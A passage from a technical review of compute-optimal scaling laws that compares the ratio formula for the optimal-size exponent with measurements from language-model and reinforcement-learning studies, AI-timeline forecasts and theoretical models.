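Kaplan and colleagues' formula gave a value close to the 0.73 they measured directly. Both values came from the same runs and the same way of counting, so their agreement was not independent evidence for either.

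Suppose, for example, that α_N and α_D are both 1/3 when all parameters are counted. Then α_C is 1/6, and the formula gives 1/2. Leaving out the embeddings of very small networks changes α_N to 1/9 and α_C to 1/12, so the formula gives 3/4. The sizes on the frontier grow with exactly the predicted exponent under both counts, but only the value of 1/2 continues to hold for large networks.

Agreement between the computed and measured exponents is therefore evidence about the shape of the learning curves. It can't show whether small networks were trained as well as they could have been, or whether the count left out a part of the network that matters less as the network grows. Finding such a bias requires changing the experiment, such as by using new training settings or a much larger network.

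The frontier's loss did not reveal the errors either. Poor training of small networks raised their loss, and leaving out the final layer understated their compute. Porian and colleagues found that the two errors nearly canceled, so the curve of best loss against compute from their first set-up closely overlapped the one from their last. α_C could therefore look right even though the measured a was about 0.85 instead of 0.50. For the formula to agree with both values of a, α_N would have to be 1.7 times as large in the corrected experiments, but Porian and colleagues did not measure α_N.

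Leaving out the loss floor distorted the individual exponents even more. Pearce and Song generated losses from formulas in which α_C is 0.155 or 0.178, then fitted them as Kaplan and colleagues had, without a floor and without counting embeddings. The fits gave only 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. α_N was also much lower in 2020, at 0.076 compared with 0.348 in the refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Much of the distortion cancels in the ratio, so the computed a was only about a third too high even though the 2020 exponents were too small by factors of about three to five.

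### How certain is 0.5?

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reanalyzed the 245 recovered runs without assuming a formula for the loss. They trained a small neural network to predict the loss from size and data, then searched its predictions for the best size at each compute budget. On runs left out of the fit, the network's average squared error was almost half that of the usual formula. The best size grew as C^0.48, versus C^0.51 from the formula. Over a millionfold increase in compute, this difference changes the recommended size by a factor of about 1.5.

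Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents depended on the range of runs included in the fit. This was true in nearly all their experiments and for Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The usual error estimates come from resampling or perturbing the runs within a single range, so they do not include this uncertainty. The researchers left a full analysis to later work and did not say how much the exponent a could change.

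In their separate fits at each network size, the data exponent for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from some outliers. Combined with α_N = 0.35, this would give a rough range for a of 0.46 to 0.63.

If the true trend bends, the fitted exponent will depend somewhat on the range of compute budgets used. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier separately and got different slopes. They concluded that at very large budgets the best networks might be even smaller than their overall fit predicted.

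The direct measurements also depend on fitting choices. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in fitting parabolas to isoFLOP profiles. If the loss is a sum of a size term and a data term, the profile is lopsided whenever α_N and α_D differ, so a fitted parabola slightly misplaces the minimum. With the refitted exponents, and sizes spread evenly around the optimum, from a tenth of it to ten times it, the error in the best size is about 1 percent at every budget. Because the error is constant, it does not affect the exponent a. The exponent changes only if the range of sizes shifts relative to the optimum as budgets grow.

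### Simpler sequences

Correctly predicting an exponent of 0.5 is not a very demanding test of a formula. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small transformers in settings where the best exponent was lower. One used artificial bigram sequences, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Others used ordinary text with maximal update parameterization (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider.

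They did not compare these exponents with the ratio formula, but we can do so using their averages. The measured values come from neural-network fits like the one above. The first and last are converted from the ratio they report between size growth and data growth.

| Layers and data | α_N | α_D | Computed a | Measured a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, bigrams, μP | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.36 | About 0.33 |
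| 2 layers, text, μP | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 | About 0.42 |
| 4 layers, text, μP | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.42 | About 0.42 |
| 2 layers, text, standard set-up | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.59 | About 0.48 |

In three of the four cases, the computed exponent is within about 0.03 of the measured one, and both are below 0.5. The bigram result is the most informative, because the formula correctly predicts that data should grow much faster than size. The formula is much less accurate for the standard set-up, where the error is about 0.1. The size exponent in that set-up varied considerably with the amount of data, so an average may describe it poorly.

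### Are the exponents universal?

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a 2026 position paper by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, proposes that current language models all share the same exponents, whatever the details of their data and design. Liu and Gore give a mechanism for each part of the loss:

- **Training.** The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities makes the learning signal fade as predictions become more confident. As a result, this part of the loss falls as the cube root of training time, and approximately of data.
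- **Width.** A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting error is proportional to 1/width.
- **Depth.** Layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth.

The parameter count is proportional to width squared times depth. Halving both the width and the depth error takes twice the width and twice the depth, or eight times the parameters, so α_N = 1/3. With α_D = 1/3 as well, α_C is 1/6, and the ratio formula gives

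a = (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2

To check this, Liu and Gore grouped existing runs by compute and found the best model size in each group. The best size grew as C^0.51 in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and as C^0.52 in Farseer, a separately trained family of models. Only the Farseer value is new evidence, because the Hoffmann value comes from the same recovered data as the earlier fits.

The value of 1/6 has weaker support than the close fit suggests. Liu and Gore fixed it in advance and fitted only the coefficient and the floor. They also assumed exponents of 1/3 in the curves they used to locate the best sizes. When they left the exponents free, they estimated α_N = 0.30 and α_D = 0.35 from the Farseer runs, each with a standard error of about 0.01. The formula then gives 0.54, close to the measured 0.52, but α_N is about three standard errors below 1/3. *Skaling* (2026) reports a better fit to the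 Farseer runs with a formula that couples size and data instead of adding a separate term for each.

The bigram experiments challenge Liu and Gore's claim, because the same kind of network had a size exponent near 1 on that simpler data. But Liu and Gore limit their claim to data in which the next token is fairly predictable, and it is less predictable in bigram data than in text. The text experiments with μP are harder to dismiss, because a change in training method coincided with an α_N of about 0.5, although the networks were very small. Outside language, Porian and colleagues cite a measured value of 0.35 for a in simple fully connected networks, so 1/2 is not a general rule for neural networks.

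If the proposal is right for language models, developers no longer need the ratio formula to find a. They still need the coefficient that sets the best number of tokens per parameter, and it is less certain than the exponent. Liu and Gore estimate 21 for Farseer and 60 ± 38 for another family, Pythia. For Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, they get 36 when they fit width and depth separately, while the coefficients of their simpler fit to total size imply 24.

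## 2023: optimal network size in single-agent reinforcement learning

AlphaZero agents get their ratings from games against one another. An agent that plays alone has only its score, usually the mean episode return (the average total reward per playthrough). *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that this score need not improve smoothly as compute grows.

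In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20. The learning curve is therefore uneven, and a slope fitted to it depends on how the game awards points as well as on how the agent learns.

The ratio of two such slopes can still depend on how the game is scored. Changing the scoring rule leaves the ratio the same only if it rescales both exponents equally, and it may not. A new rule can stretch the range of scores that frontier agents reach and compress the range that converged agents reach, which changes α_C and α_N by different factors. The best size itself depends only on which network scores highest at a given budget, so any rule that ranks the agents in the same order gives the same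 best size.

### Compute as the measure of performance

Hilton and colleagues replaced the return with a measure called intrinsic performance (I). An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed for a network of any size, trained in the same way, to reach the same return, averaged over random seeds. For example, if an agent used 10^16 FLOPs to reach a return of 15, but a network of the best size needs only 4 × 10^15, the agent's intrinsic performance is the smaller figure. An agent on the compute-optimal frontier has an intrinsic performance equal to the compute it used, whatever the game's scoring rule.

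They propose that intrinsic performance follows the law

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

E is the number of interactions with the environment. It corresponds to D, so α_E is the data exponent. N_c, E_c and β are positive constants. The right side is the same sum of a size term and a data term as in the simplest language-model case, but I^(−β) replaces the loss above its floor.

In units where C = NE, the best size therefore satisfies the same balance condition:

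α_N · (N_c/N)^α_N = α_E · (E_c/E)^α_E

This leads to the same optimal-size exponent as before, with α_E in place of α_D:

N_opt ∝ C^a, with a = 1/(1 + α_N/α_E)

The ratio formula gives the same exponent. On the frontier, I equals C, and the whole right side of the law is a fixed multiple of the size term. C^(−β) is then proportional to N^(−α_N), which means that N grows as C^(β/α_N). Both results describe the same networks, so

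a = β/α_N, with 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E

Here β and α_N are the compute and parameter exponents of the performance measure I^β. For StarPilot's easy mode, Hilton and colleagues fitted α_N = 0.318 and α_E = 0.604. These give β = 0.208, and both expressions for a give 0.65. This agreement is not evidence for the ratio formula, because β was calculated from the other two exponents rather than measured separately.

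The procedure fits the law to entire learning curves, because locating the frontier directly would take many network sizes and many repeated runs. A search program proposes values for α_N, α_E and N_c, and β and E_c follow algebraically. The program then calculates the intrinsic performance that the law predicts at every point of every curve, and finds the increasing function that best converts returns into those predictions. It keeps the constants that give the smallest error. Because the function can take any increasing shape, it accounts for the game's uneven difficulty.

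The law could still have failed this test, because it must predict the same intrinsic performance for any two agents that earn the same return, even when one has more parameters and the other has more experience. Hilton and colleagues found that the law fits closely in all their environments once they exclude an initial period of training.

### Games, Dota 2 and handwritten digits

They trained agents on three kinds of task with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a close relative called PPG. PPO is a common algorithm that updates an agent from its recent experience while limiting how far each update changes its behavior.

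- **Procgen.** CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot are video games from a benchmark called Procgen, each with an easy and a hard mode. The agents used convolutional networks and trained for 200 million interactions. One set of experiments varied the width of the networks, from 1/64 of the usual parameter count to 8 times it, and another varied the depth.
- **Dota 2.** This is a battle game, here in a version for one player against one. The agents used LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next, and trained for 13.6 to 82.6 billion interactions.
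- **MNIST.** The agent sees a handwritten digit from a standard collection at each time step and earns 1 point for naming it correctly. Training lasted about 34 million interactions.

The optimal-size exponent came out at about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the MNIST task. For Procgen it was lower:

| Game and mode | a, varying width | a, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 0.57 |
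| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The differences between the games' exponents probably don't come from the games themselves, since StarPilot has the highest exponent of the three in both modes when the networks grow in width and the lowest in both when they grow in depth. The averages of the two columns are much closer together, at 0.48 and 0.54. Some of the individual values also come from a narrow range of network sizes. The 0.40 for FruitBot's easy mode covers only a factor of nine in parameters, while the Dota 2 exponent covers a factor of about 4,000.

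### Inferred optima

In the plot of optimal size against compute, every line passes exactly through its points because, as Hilton and colleagues warn, the points come from the fitted law. They took each network size they had trained and calculated the compute budget at which the law makes that size the best, so the match doesn't confirm the law. Neumann and Gros, by contrast, compared their predicted slope with the sizes of agents that actually reached the frontier. The evidence from Hilton and colleagues is how closely the law fits the learning curves, and that evidence supports the value of a only as far as the law is right.

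Two of the environments allow a stricter fit because each has a performance measure that improves smoothly without conversion. A CoinRun episode returns 10 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise, so the ratio of failures to successes can replace I^(−β). Hilton and colleagues dropped the early data in which this ratio was above 0.5 and refitted the law.

| CoinRun mode and measure | α_N | β | a |
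|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, intrinsic performance | 0.542 | 0.249 | 0.46 |
| Easy, failure ratio | 0.899 | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| Hard, intrinsic performance | 0.759 | 0.328 | 0.43 |
| Hard, failure ratio | 0.833 | 0.402 | 0.48 |

In the easy mode, β nearly doubled and α_N rose by two thirds, but their ratio rose by only 0.07. The optimal-size exponent was again more stable than the two exponents used to calculate it.

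For Dota 2, the smooth measure is TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Replacing intrinsic performance with an exponential function of TrueSkill lowered a from 0.76 to 0.73. This function fit the strongest agents poorly, perhaps because their family of networks has a maximum attainable skill. Hilton and colleagues tried two formulas that include such a maximum. The estimated maximum was 35 with one formula and 54 with the other, but both gave a value of about 0.76 for a.

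Where no such measure exists, the law can't predict how well an agent will do with a larger budget, because return can be converted to intrinsic performance only if some agent has already reached that return. In StarPilot's hard mode, for example, the law predicts that an infinitely wide network would match the largest trained network's final return with about half as many interactions, but it predicts nothing about higher returns. Zheng and colleagues, whose criticism of untested laws also applies to this study, later used a single-agent variant of Elo because the mean return did not extrapolate.

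### Learning rates, drifting exponents and the case for 0.5

Hilton and colleagues advise against conclusions that depend on the exact values of their exponents, partly because of the learning-rate schedule. Tuning a schedule for every budget would have been difficult and taken a lot of compute, so they took snapshots at different points of the same run instead of training a separate run for each budget. To reduce the resulting error, they looked for one schedule that works at many budgets. A program tried doubling the batch size during training on StarPilot and kept each change that helped, so the batch size grew roughly as E^0.84. They used this schedule for Procgen and MNIST, but the earlier Dota 2 runs had no such schedule.

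For language models, matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent a by only about 0.03. Omitting some parameters from the count had a much larger effect, and the Dota 2 count also omits some. It includes only the LSTM, which had as few as 512 parameters, and not the embedding layer that feeds it. If this omission affects the exponent as it did for language models, the Dota 2 value of 0.76 is too high.

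The exponents also changed during training. On the MNIST task, α_E was significantly lower early on than in the last period, which ran from about 4 million to 34 million interactions. A lower α_E means a lower a. In the simplest version of the task, α_N = 0.263 and α_E = 1.05, so a is 0.80, and halving α_E would reduce it to 0.67. Hilton and colleagues therefore used only the last period, when the learning curves are most likely to reach the frontier. In the harder versions, the larger networks had not reached the frontier by the end of training, so the law had to be extrapolated to their best stopping points. The exponents for those versions are probably too low.

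These results bear on what the paper calls an intriguing conjecture, that a would be about 0.5 in every domain if researchers measured it carefully enough. The language-model value of 0.5 and some theoretical work support the conjecture, and the Procgen averages fit it. The MNIST results are harder to reconcile with it, because correcting for the under-trained networks would move their exponents further from 0.5. However, poorly tuned settings could have biased the exponents in the opposite direction from under-training, and Hilton and colleagues consider their results inconclusive.

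### How far ahead the agent looks for rewards

The exponents for different tasks lie between 0.4 and 0.8, but the coefficients, which set the height of each line, differ by orders of magnitude. Dota 2 and the simplest MNIST task have similar exponents, yet a network of the same size needs around 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to be compute-optimal. At an exponent of 0.76, the best network for a given budget is therefore about 300 times smaller for Dota 2 than for the MNIST task. A gap of 0.12 between two exponents would produce a difference that large only if compute grew by a factor of about 10^21.

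Hilton and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from the horizon length, roughly the number of time steps over which the algorithm counts rewards when evaluating an action. In their MNIST task, they can change the horizon without changing anything else. The agent's answer for one digit doesn't affect the next digit, so only the immediate reward depends on that answer. Crediting the answer with later rewards too adds noise to the learning signal.

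A discount rate γ controls the amount of noise. A reward k steps later counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, and γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) corresponds to a horizon of h steps. The later rewards are independent, so their variances add:

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4

This is the variance of the noise, in units of the variance of one reward. It is 0 for a horizon of 1 step, 3.5 for 16 steps and 63.5 for 256. The variance of each weight update therefore has a fixed part, which comes from the task, and a part that grows almost in proportion to h. Making the batch c times as large cancels a c-fold increase in variance. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to h.

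The experiments largely agreed with the prediction. Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions needed to reach 99 percent accuracy at horizons from 1 to 256, and found that the count increased almost linearly with the horizon. The linear fit was worse for large networks and short horizons, where the count sometimes even fell as the horizon grew, probably because of poorly chosen settings.

Once the horizon is long enough for the fixed part to be negligible, doubling the horizon should double the compute at which each network size is best. This would shift the line of optimal size against compute sideways without changing its slope, so the horizon would affect the coefficient but not the exponent. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, cites this as an established result. The measured exponents support it less clearly, since they fell from 0.80 at a horizon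 of 1 to 0.66 at 256. Hilton and colleagues attribute the fall to the under-trained networks, which is plausible, but the case for a constant exponent still rests mainly on theory.

The fixed part is also substantial in these experiments. According to the fitted lines, when the horizon grows 256-fold, the budget at which a million-parameter network is best rises only about fivefold, and the budget for a 100,000-parameter network rises about 2.5-fold.

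Real tasks rarely have independent time steps. An agent in Dota 2 has to explore, and its actions may be rewarded only much later. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the relevant horizon in such tasks is the delay between using the skills the agent is currently learning and receiving the reward, which could grow during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. If so, the changing horizon could affect the exponent too.

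The coefficients also depend on how network size is measured. Optimal networks in the Procgen depth experiments seemed much smaller than those in the width experiments, but the parameter counts for the depth experiments excluded the final layer, which contained between 16 and 90 percent of the parameters and accounted for at most 2 percent of the arithmetic. When Hilton and colleagues measured size in FLOPs per forward pass, the two sets of lines were much closer together.

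### When the environment is expensive to run

So far the budget has paid only for the network. A simulated environment needs compute as well, and if one step of it takes as much as running a network of N_e parameters, the total cost is (N + N_e)E. The balance condition becomes

(1 + N_e/N) · α_N · (N_c/N)^α_N = α_E · (E_c/E)^α_E

When the network takes much less compute to run than the environment, enlarging it adds almost nothing to total compute, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small. Hilton and colleagues therefore conclude that such a small network is usually inefficient. Once N is far above N_e, the environment's share of compute becomes negligible and the original power law holds again.

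The slope is different below that point. If N_e is much larger than N, total compute is nearly proportional to E alone, and the condition gives an optimal size that grows as C^(α_E/(1+α_N)). With the constants for CoinRun's easy mode, the exponent is 0.30 instead of 0.46. Measuring the optimal size against total compute in a slow simulator could therefore give a low exponent that would not hold for larger networks.

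### From the size of a brain to a training budget

Most uses of the optimal-size exponent predict a network size from a compute budget, but forecasters have also used it to estimate the budget from the size. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra announced a report that estimates when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Its method, known as biological anchors, uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation such a system needs.

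Several of its estimates begin with the brain's computing speed and convert it into a parameter count. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the report, the target is about 10^15 parameters, compared with about 10^11 for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Scaling laws then give the amount of training data for a network of that size. Since N_opt grows as C^a, the compute for which a given size is best grows as

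C ∝ N^(1/a)

For a network 10^4 times larger, the required increase in compute is 10^(4/a):

| a | Source of the exponent | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | MNIST task, horizon of 1 | 10^5 |
| 0.73 | Language models, 2020 | 10^5.5 |
| 0.62 | Connect Four | 10^6.5 |
| 0.56 | Cotra's report | 10^7.2 |
| 0.50 | Language models, 2022 | 10^8 |
| 0.40 | FruitBot, easy mode | 10^10 |

The compute estimate varies by a factor of about 300 across the exponents for language models alone, and by a factor of 100,000 across those from Hilton and colleagues' experiments. Even using a = 0.55 instead of 0.50 makes the estimate about five times lower. Hilton and colleagues note that the method is particularly sensitive to this exponent because it extrapolates so far, and they had found the exponent difficult to measure precisely.

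*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives Cotra's own figure. Her earlier report had assumed, based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' results, that data grows as N^0.8, so compute grows as N^1.8 and a is 0.56. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that data should grow in proportion to N, which raises the estimate of training compute about sixfold for a network 10^4 times larger.

The update raised the estimate because biological anchors fixes the network's size, and a network of that size needs more data to be compute-optimal. Some readers expected the estimate to fall, since a better division of a budget between size and data reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. The higher estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the brain's size is the right target. One reader objected that brains face different constraints, since a longer childhood is a disadvantage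 for an animal, while a developer can easily get more text. A much smaller network trained on more data might then do as well.

The coefficient adds even more uncertainty than the exponent. Cotra multiplied the data requirement by an effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the system helped, and named this horizon as the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists horizon ranges spanning 1 to 10^9 seconds, with central estimates of about 10^32 FLOPs for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^37 for long ones.

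The MNIST experiments support part of this scheme. A longer horizon increases the data requirement, but less than proportionally, because part of the requirement doesn't depend on the horizon. The experiments leave out rare rewards and the need to explore, which would raise the requirement. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, casts more doubt on the whole approach. A developer can do most of the training on tasks with quick feedback, as language models do when they learn to predict the next token, and save a slow task such as running a company for the end. Running a company might seem to have a horizon 10^8 times longer than balancing a pole, but multiplying by that horizon would then greatly overestimate the compute.

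The forecast put the median date around 2050, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mainly to underestimated growth in effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, rather than to the horizon or the choice of anchor. The forecast assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than expected.

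Faster growth also makes the predicted date less sensitive to errors in the exponent a. A network 10^4 times larger requires about 35 times more compute if the exponent is 0.50 rather than 0.62. That difference is nearly three years of progress at the assumed rate, but only about a year and a half at the actual one. For the full range of exponents from 0.40 to 0.80, the uncertainty in the date falls from nine years to five.

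## 2024–2026: conditions under which the formula fails

The ratio formula gives the right exponent when all networks on the compute-optimal frontier reach the same fraction of their converged performance. This condition holds when the loss is the sum of a size term and a data term, and also for a more general loss that Meta researchers proposed in 2026. It fails in parts of a mathematical model of learning, when training data run out, and in board games where large networks learn badly.

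### When size and data interact

If loss is a plain sum of a size term and a data term, extra parameters reduce it by the same amount however much data the network trains on. *Skaling* tested this on Farseer, a public family of about 400 language-model runs, and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. It therefore raises the whole sum to a power k:

L − L_∞ = (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k

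With k = 1, this is the plain sum. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 for Farseer and for SK-Grid, a set of Meta's own runs. It was closer to 1, between 0.77 and 0.90, for models trained on code and for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs.

With unlimited data only the size term remains, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−kp) and

α_N = kp

The power k has no effect on the best size, because the network with the smallest sum also has the smallest kth power of that sum. The best size therefore grows as C^(q/(p+q)), as it does for a plain sum, and the expression in brackets falls as C^(−pq/(p+q)). Raising it to the power k gives

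α_C = kpq/(p + q)

Dividing by α_N cancels k and leaves q/(p + q), which is the correct a. The constant-fraction condition also holds, because at every budget a frontier network's loss above the floor is (1 + p/q)^k times its converged value. With the constants fitted to Farseer, this factor is 1.28.

The formula still holds, but the exponents put into it may be unreliable. Fitting a plain sum to the Farseer runs gives α_N = 0.27 and α_C = 0.13, while the coupled form gives 0.13 and 0.07. Switching to the coupled form roughly halves both exponents and raises α_C/α_N from 0.47 to 0.55.

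The plain sum is also more sensitive to which runs go into the fit. *Skaling* repeated its fits using only the cheap edges of each grid, where either the network is small or the training is short. The fitted exponents imply these values of a:

| Runs | Fitted form | a, full grid | a, cheap edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Plain sum | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SK-Grid | Plain sum | 0.48 | 0.41 |
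| SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A check that assumes neither form favors the coupled one. The Meta researchers estimated the slope of the Farseer loss surface directly from neighboring runs and looked for the points where a 1 percent increase in size and a 1 percent increase in data reduce the loss equally. Two ways of estimating the slopes both gave a best size that grows as about C^0.57. (Liu and Gore's estimate for the same family was 0.52.)

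*Skaling* reports that the plain sum and the coupled form differ 100-fold in optimal tokens per parameter at frontier compute, but its detailed comparison shows a smaller gap. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the optimal ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the plain sum and 20 to 40 under the coupled form and the direct estimates, a 10- to 19-fold difference. The fitted exponents imply that this gap grows as C^0.14, so it would not reach 100-fold until somewhere between 10^30 and 10^33 FLOPs.

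At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, one recommendation is about 94 billion parameters and the other is 290 to 410 billion. That budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest in the fitted grid, so neither recommendation has been tested. The direction of the error also varies. On Farseer, the plain sum recommends networks that are too small, but on SK-Grid its value of a is slightly higher than the coupled value.

### A model with exponents that can be derived

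In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied a learning problem simple enough that its scaling exponents can be derived mathematically. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and the jth number has a typical size of j^(−α). The target is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights j^(−β). They call α the data complexity and β the target complexity.

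A fixed random matrix maps the input to d numbers, and the model learns one weight for each, so d is the parameter count. Each training step draws a new example and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on it. Training for r steps takes compute proportional to r·d.

Apart from constant factors, the loss is a sum of four terms:

- **Converged loss.** This is the part of the target that d mixed numbers cannot express. It falls as d grows and does not depend on r.
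- **Unlearned target.** This is what the model could learn easily but has not learned yet. It falls with r alone.
- **Distortion.** The random mixing scatters a little of the most important input over many weak directions, which take a long time to learn. This term falls with both d and r.
- **Sampling noise.** Training on one example at a time makes each step inexact. This term also falls with r alone.

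With a data complexity of 1 and a target complexity of 0.75, the four terms are

d^(−2), r^(−1.25), d^(−1)·r^(−0.5) and r^(−1.5)

The noise is always smaller than the unlearned target here, so it can be ignored. At first the unlearned target is the largest term, and a smaller network does better at a fixed budget because it can take more steps. Distortion becomes the largest term once r exceeds d^(4/3). At a fixed budget, distortion is proportional to d^(−0.5), so from then on a larger network does better. The best network is therefore the one whose compute budget runs out just as distortion becomes the largest term.

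At that point r = d^(4/3), so C is proportional to d^(7/3) and the best size grows as C^(3/7). The true a is therefore 0.43. The loss there is d^(−5/3), or C^(−5/7), which gives α_C = 0.71. Converged loss falls as d^(−2), so α_N = 2, and the ratio formula gives

α_C/α_N = 0.71/2 = 0.36

The formula underestimates the optimal network size because compute-optimal networks stop training further from convergence as they get larger. A network of size d takes about d^2 steps to converge, but the compute-optimal network stops after d^(4/3), when its loss is still d^(1/3) times the converged value. That multiple roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in size. After a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the formula would give about half the optimal size.

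This example lies in what Paquette and colleagues call Phase II, where α and β are both above 0.5 and β is below α. Throughout Phase II, the published exponents are

a = β/(α + β), α_C = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2(α + β)) and α_N = 2α

Subtracting the ratio from a leaves a shortfall of

(2α − 1)(2β − 1)/(4α(α + β))

Both brackets are positive in Phase II, so the formula always underestimates a there. The error shrinks to zero only at the edges of the phase, where α or β equals 0.5.

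Two of the four phases are subdivided, making seven regions in total. The table shows one example from each region, except that the three parts of Phase I share a row because the formula is exact in all of them.

| Phase | Example α, β | Terms that balance at the best size | True a | α_C/α_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 0.25 | Unlearned target and converged loss | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| II | 1, 0.75 | Unlearned target and distortion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
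| III | 1, 1.5 | Sampling noise and distortion | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| IVa | 0.4, 1 | Sampling noise and converged loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IVb | 0.27, 1 | Unlearned target and sampling noise | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The formula holds whenever converged loss is one of the two balancing terms, because the frontier loss is then a fixed multiple of it. The formula fails when two other terms balance, since converged loss then does not determine the optimal size and α_N, its exponent, is the wrong divisor.

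Throughout Phase III, the compute-optimal size grows as C^0.5 whatever the data and target, but the formula's ratio is below 0.5 and depends on α. An observed exponent of 0.5 therefore does not show that the formula would have predicted it.

Simulations support the derivation. Paquette and colleagues trained models with 200 to 12,800 parameters on the boundary between Phases II and III and measured α_C = 0.648, against 0.643 in theory. Two methods of estimating the optimal size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against 0.5 in theory. Here α = β = 0.7, so α_N = 1.4, and the ratio formula gives 0.46 from the measured α_C, about 0.05 or 0.06 below the measured size exponents.

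In this model, α_N can also depend heavily on training length. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.75, suppose a researcher trains every size for the same number of steps and stops while distortion is still the largest term. The loss then varies as d^(−1), so α_N is 1 and the ratio is 0.71. With much longer training, α_N rises to 2 and the ratio falls to 0.36, passing the true value of 0.43 on the way. Neumann and Gros also saw α_N rise with training length in their AlphaZero agents, but that alone doesn't show that distortion was the cause.

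It is unclear which phase, if any, describes a real neural network. The model is linear, its targets contain no noise, and its learning rate stays constant. Paquette and colleagues say that a different training algorithm could change the exponents in Phases III and IV, where sampling noise matters. They also found that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one high-end GPU. Near a phase boundary, a power law fitted to small networks may therefore differ from the one large networks follow.

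### Training repeatedly on the same data

So far every training example has been new. When developers run out of new data, they can keep spending compute by repeating the examples they have. *Practical Scaling Laws* models this with separate symbols for D, now the number of distinct examples, and T, the total number of examples seen, including repeats. The loss rises from its floor toward the loss of an untrained network as a quantity h increases:

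h = A/N^p + B/T^q + G·N^g/D^s

The last term stands for overfitting. A larger network can memorize more of its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Increasing the number of distinct examples reduces this problem.

At a fixed compute budget, T is proportional to C/N. If distinct data are plentiful, the overfitting term is negligible and the best size grows as C^(q/(p+q)), so the ratio formula works. If D stays fixed while compute grows, the B term disappears instead, and the best size approaches a limit:

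N_max = (pA·D^s/(gG))^(1/(p+g))

A network larger than this does worse even with unlimited compute. The paper says that more compute on the same data eventually requires a smaller network, but in its equation the best size levels off and does not shrink.

*Practical Scaling Laws* fitted constants to a published set of language-model runs with repeated data. To illustrate how this happens, the table applies those constants to 0.8 billion distinct tokens, with compute equal to 6NT.

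| Compute (FLOPs) | Best size (parameters) | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^17 | 56 million | 3 |
| 2 × 10^18 | 113 million | 4 |
| 7 × 10^18 | 225 million | 7 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 450 million | 23 |
| 3.5 × 10^20 | 563 million | 129 |
| Unlimited | About 590 million | Unlimited |

Between the first two rows, the best size grows as C^0.64. Extrapolating that trend to 3.5 × 10^20 FLOPs would give a network of about 3 billion parameters, five times too large. The individual values are rough because the overfitting constants are uncertain. For example, the fitted g is 0.79, with a 95 percent range of 0.61 to 1.70.

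The ratio formula fails near the limit. As model size increases, converged performance improves, levels off and then gets worse, so it has no single exponent. The frontier also levels off. Both slopes and the true a approach zero, but the ratio of two near-zero slopes can take almost any value.

The clearest direct evidence for such a limit comes from handwritten digits. *Practical Scaling Laws* trained networks with 13,000 to 74 million parameters on up to 60,000 images, with ten random seeds for each combination. When trained on all the images, networks with about 250,000 parameters had the lowest loss. The paper recorded the best loss at any point in training, so training the large networks for too long doesn't explain the result.

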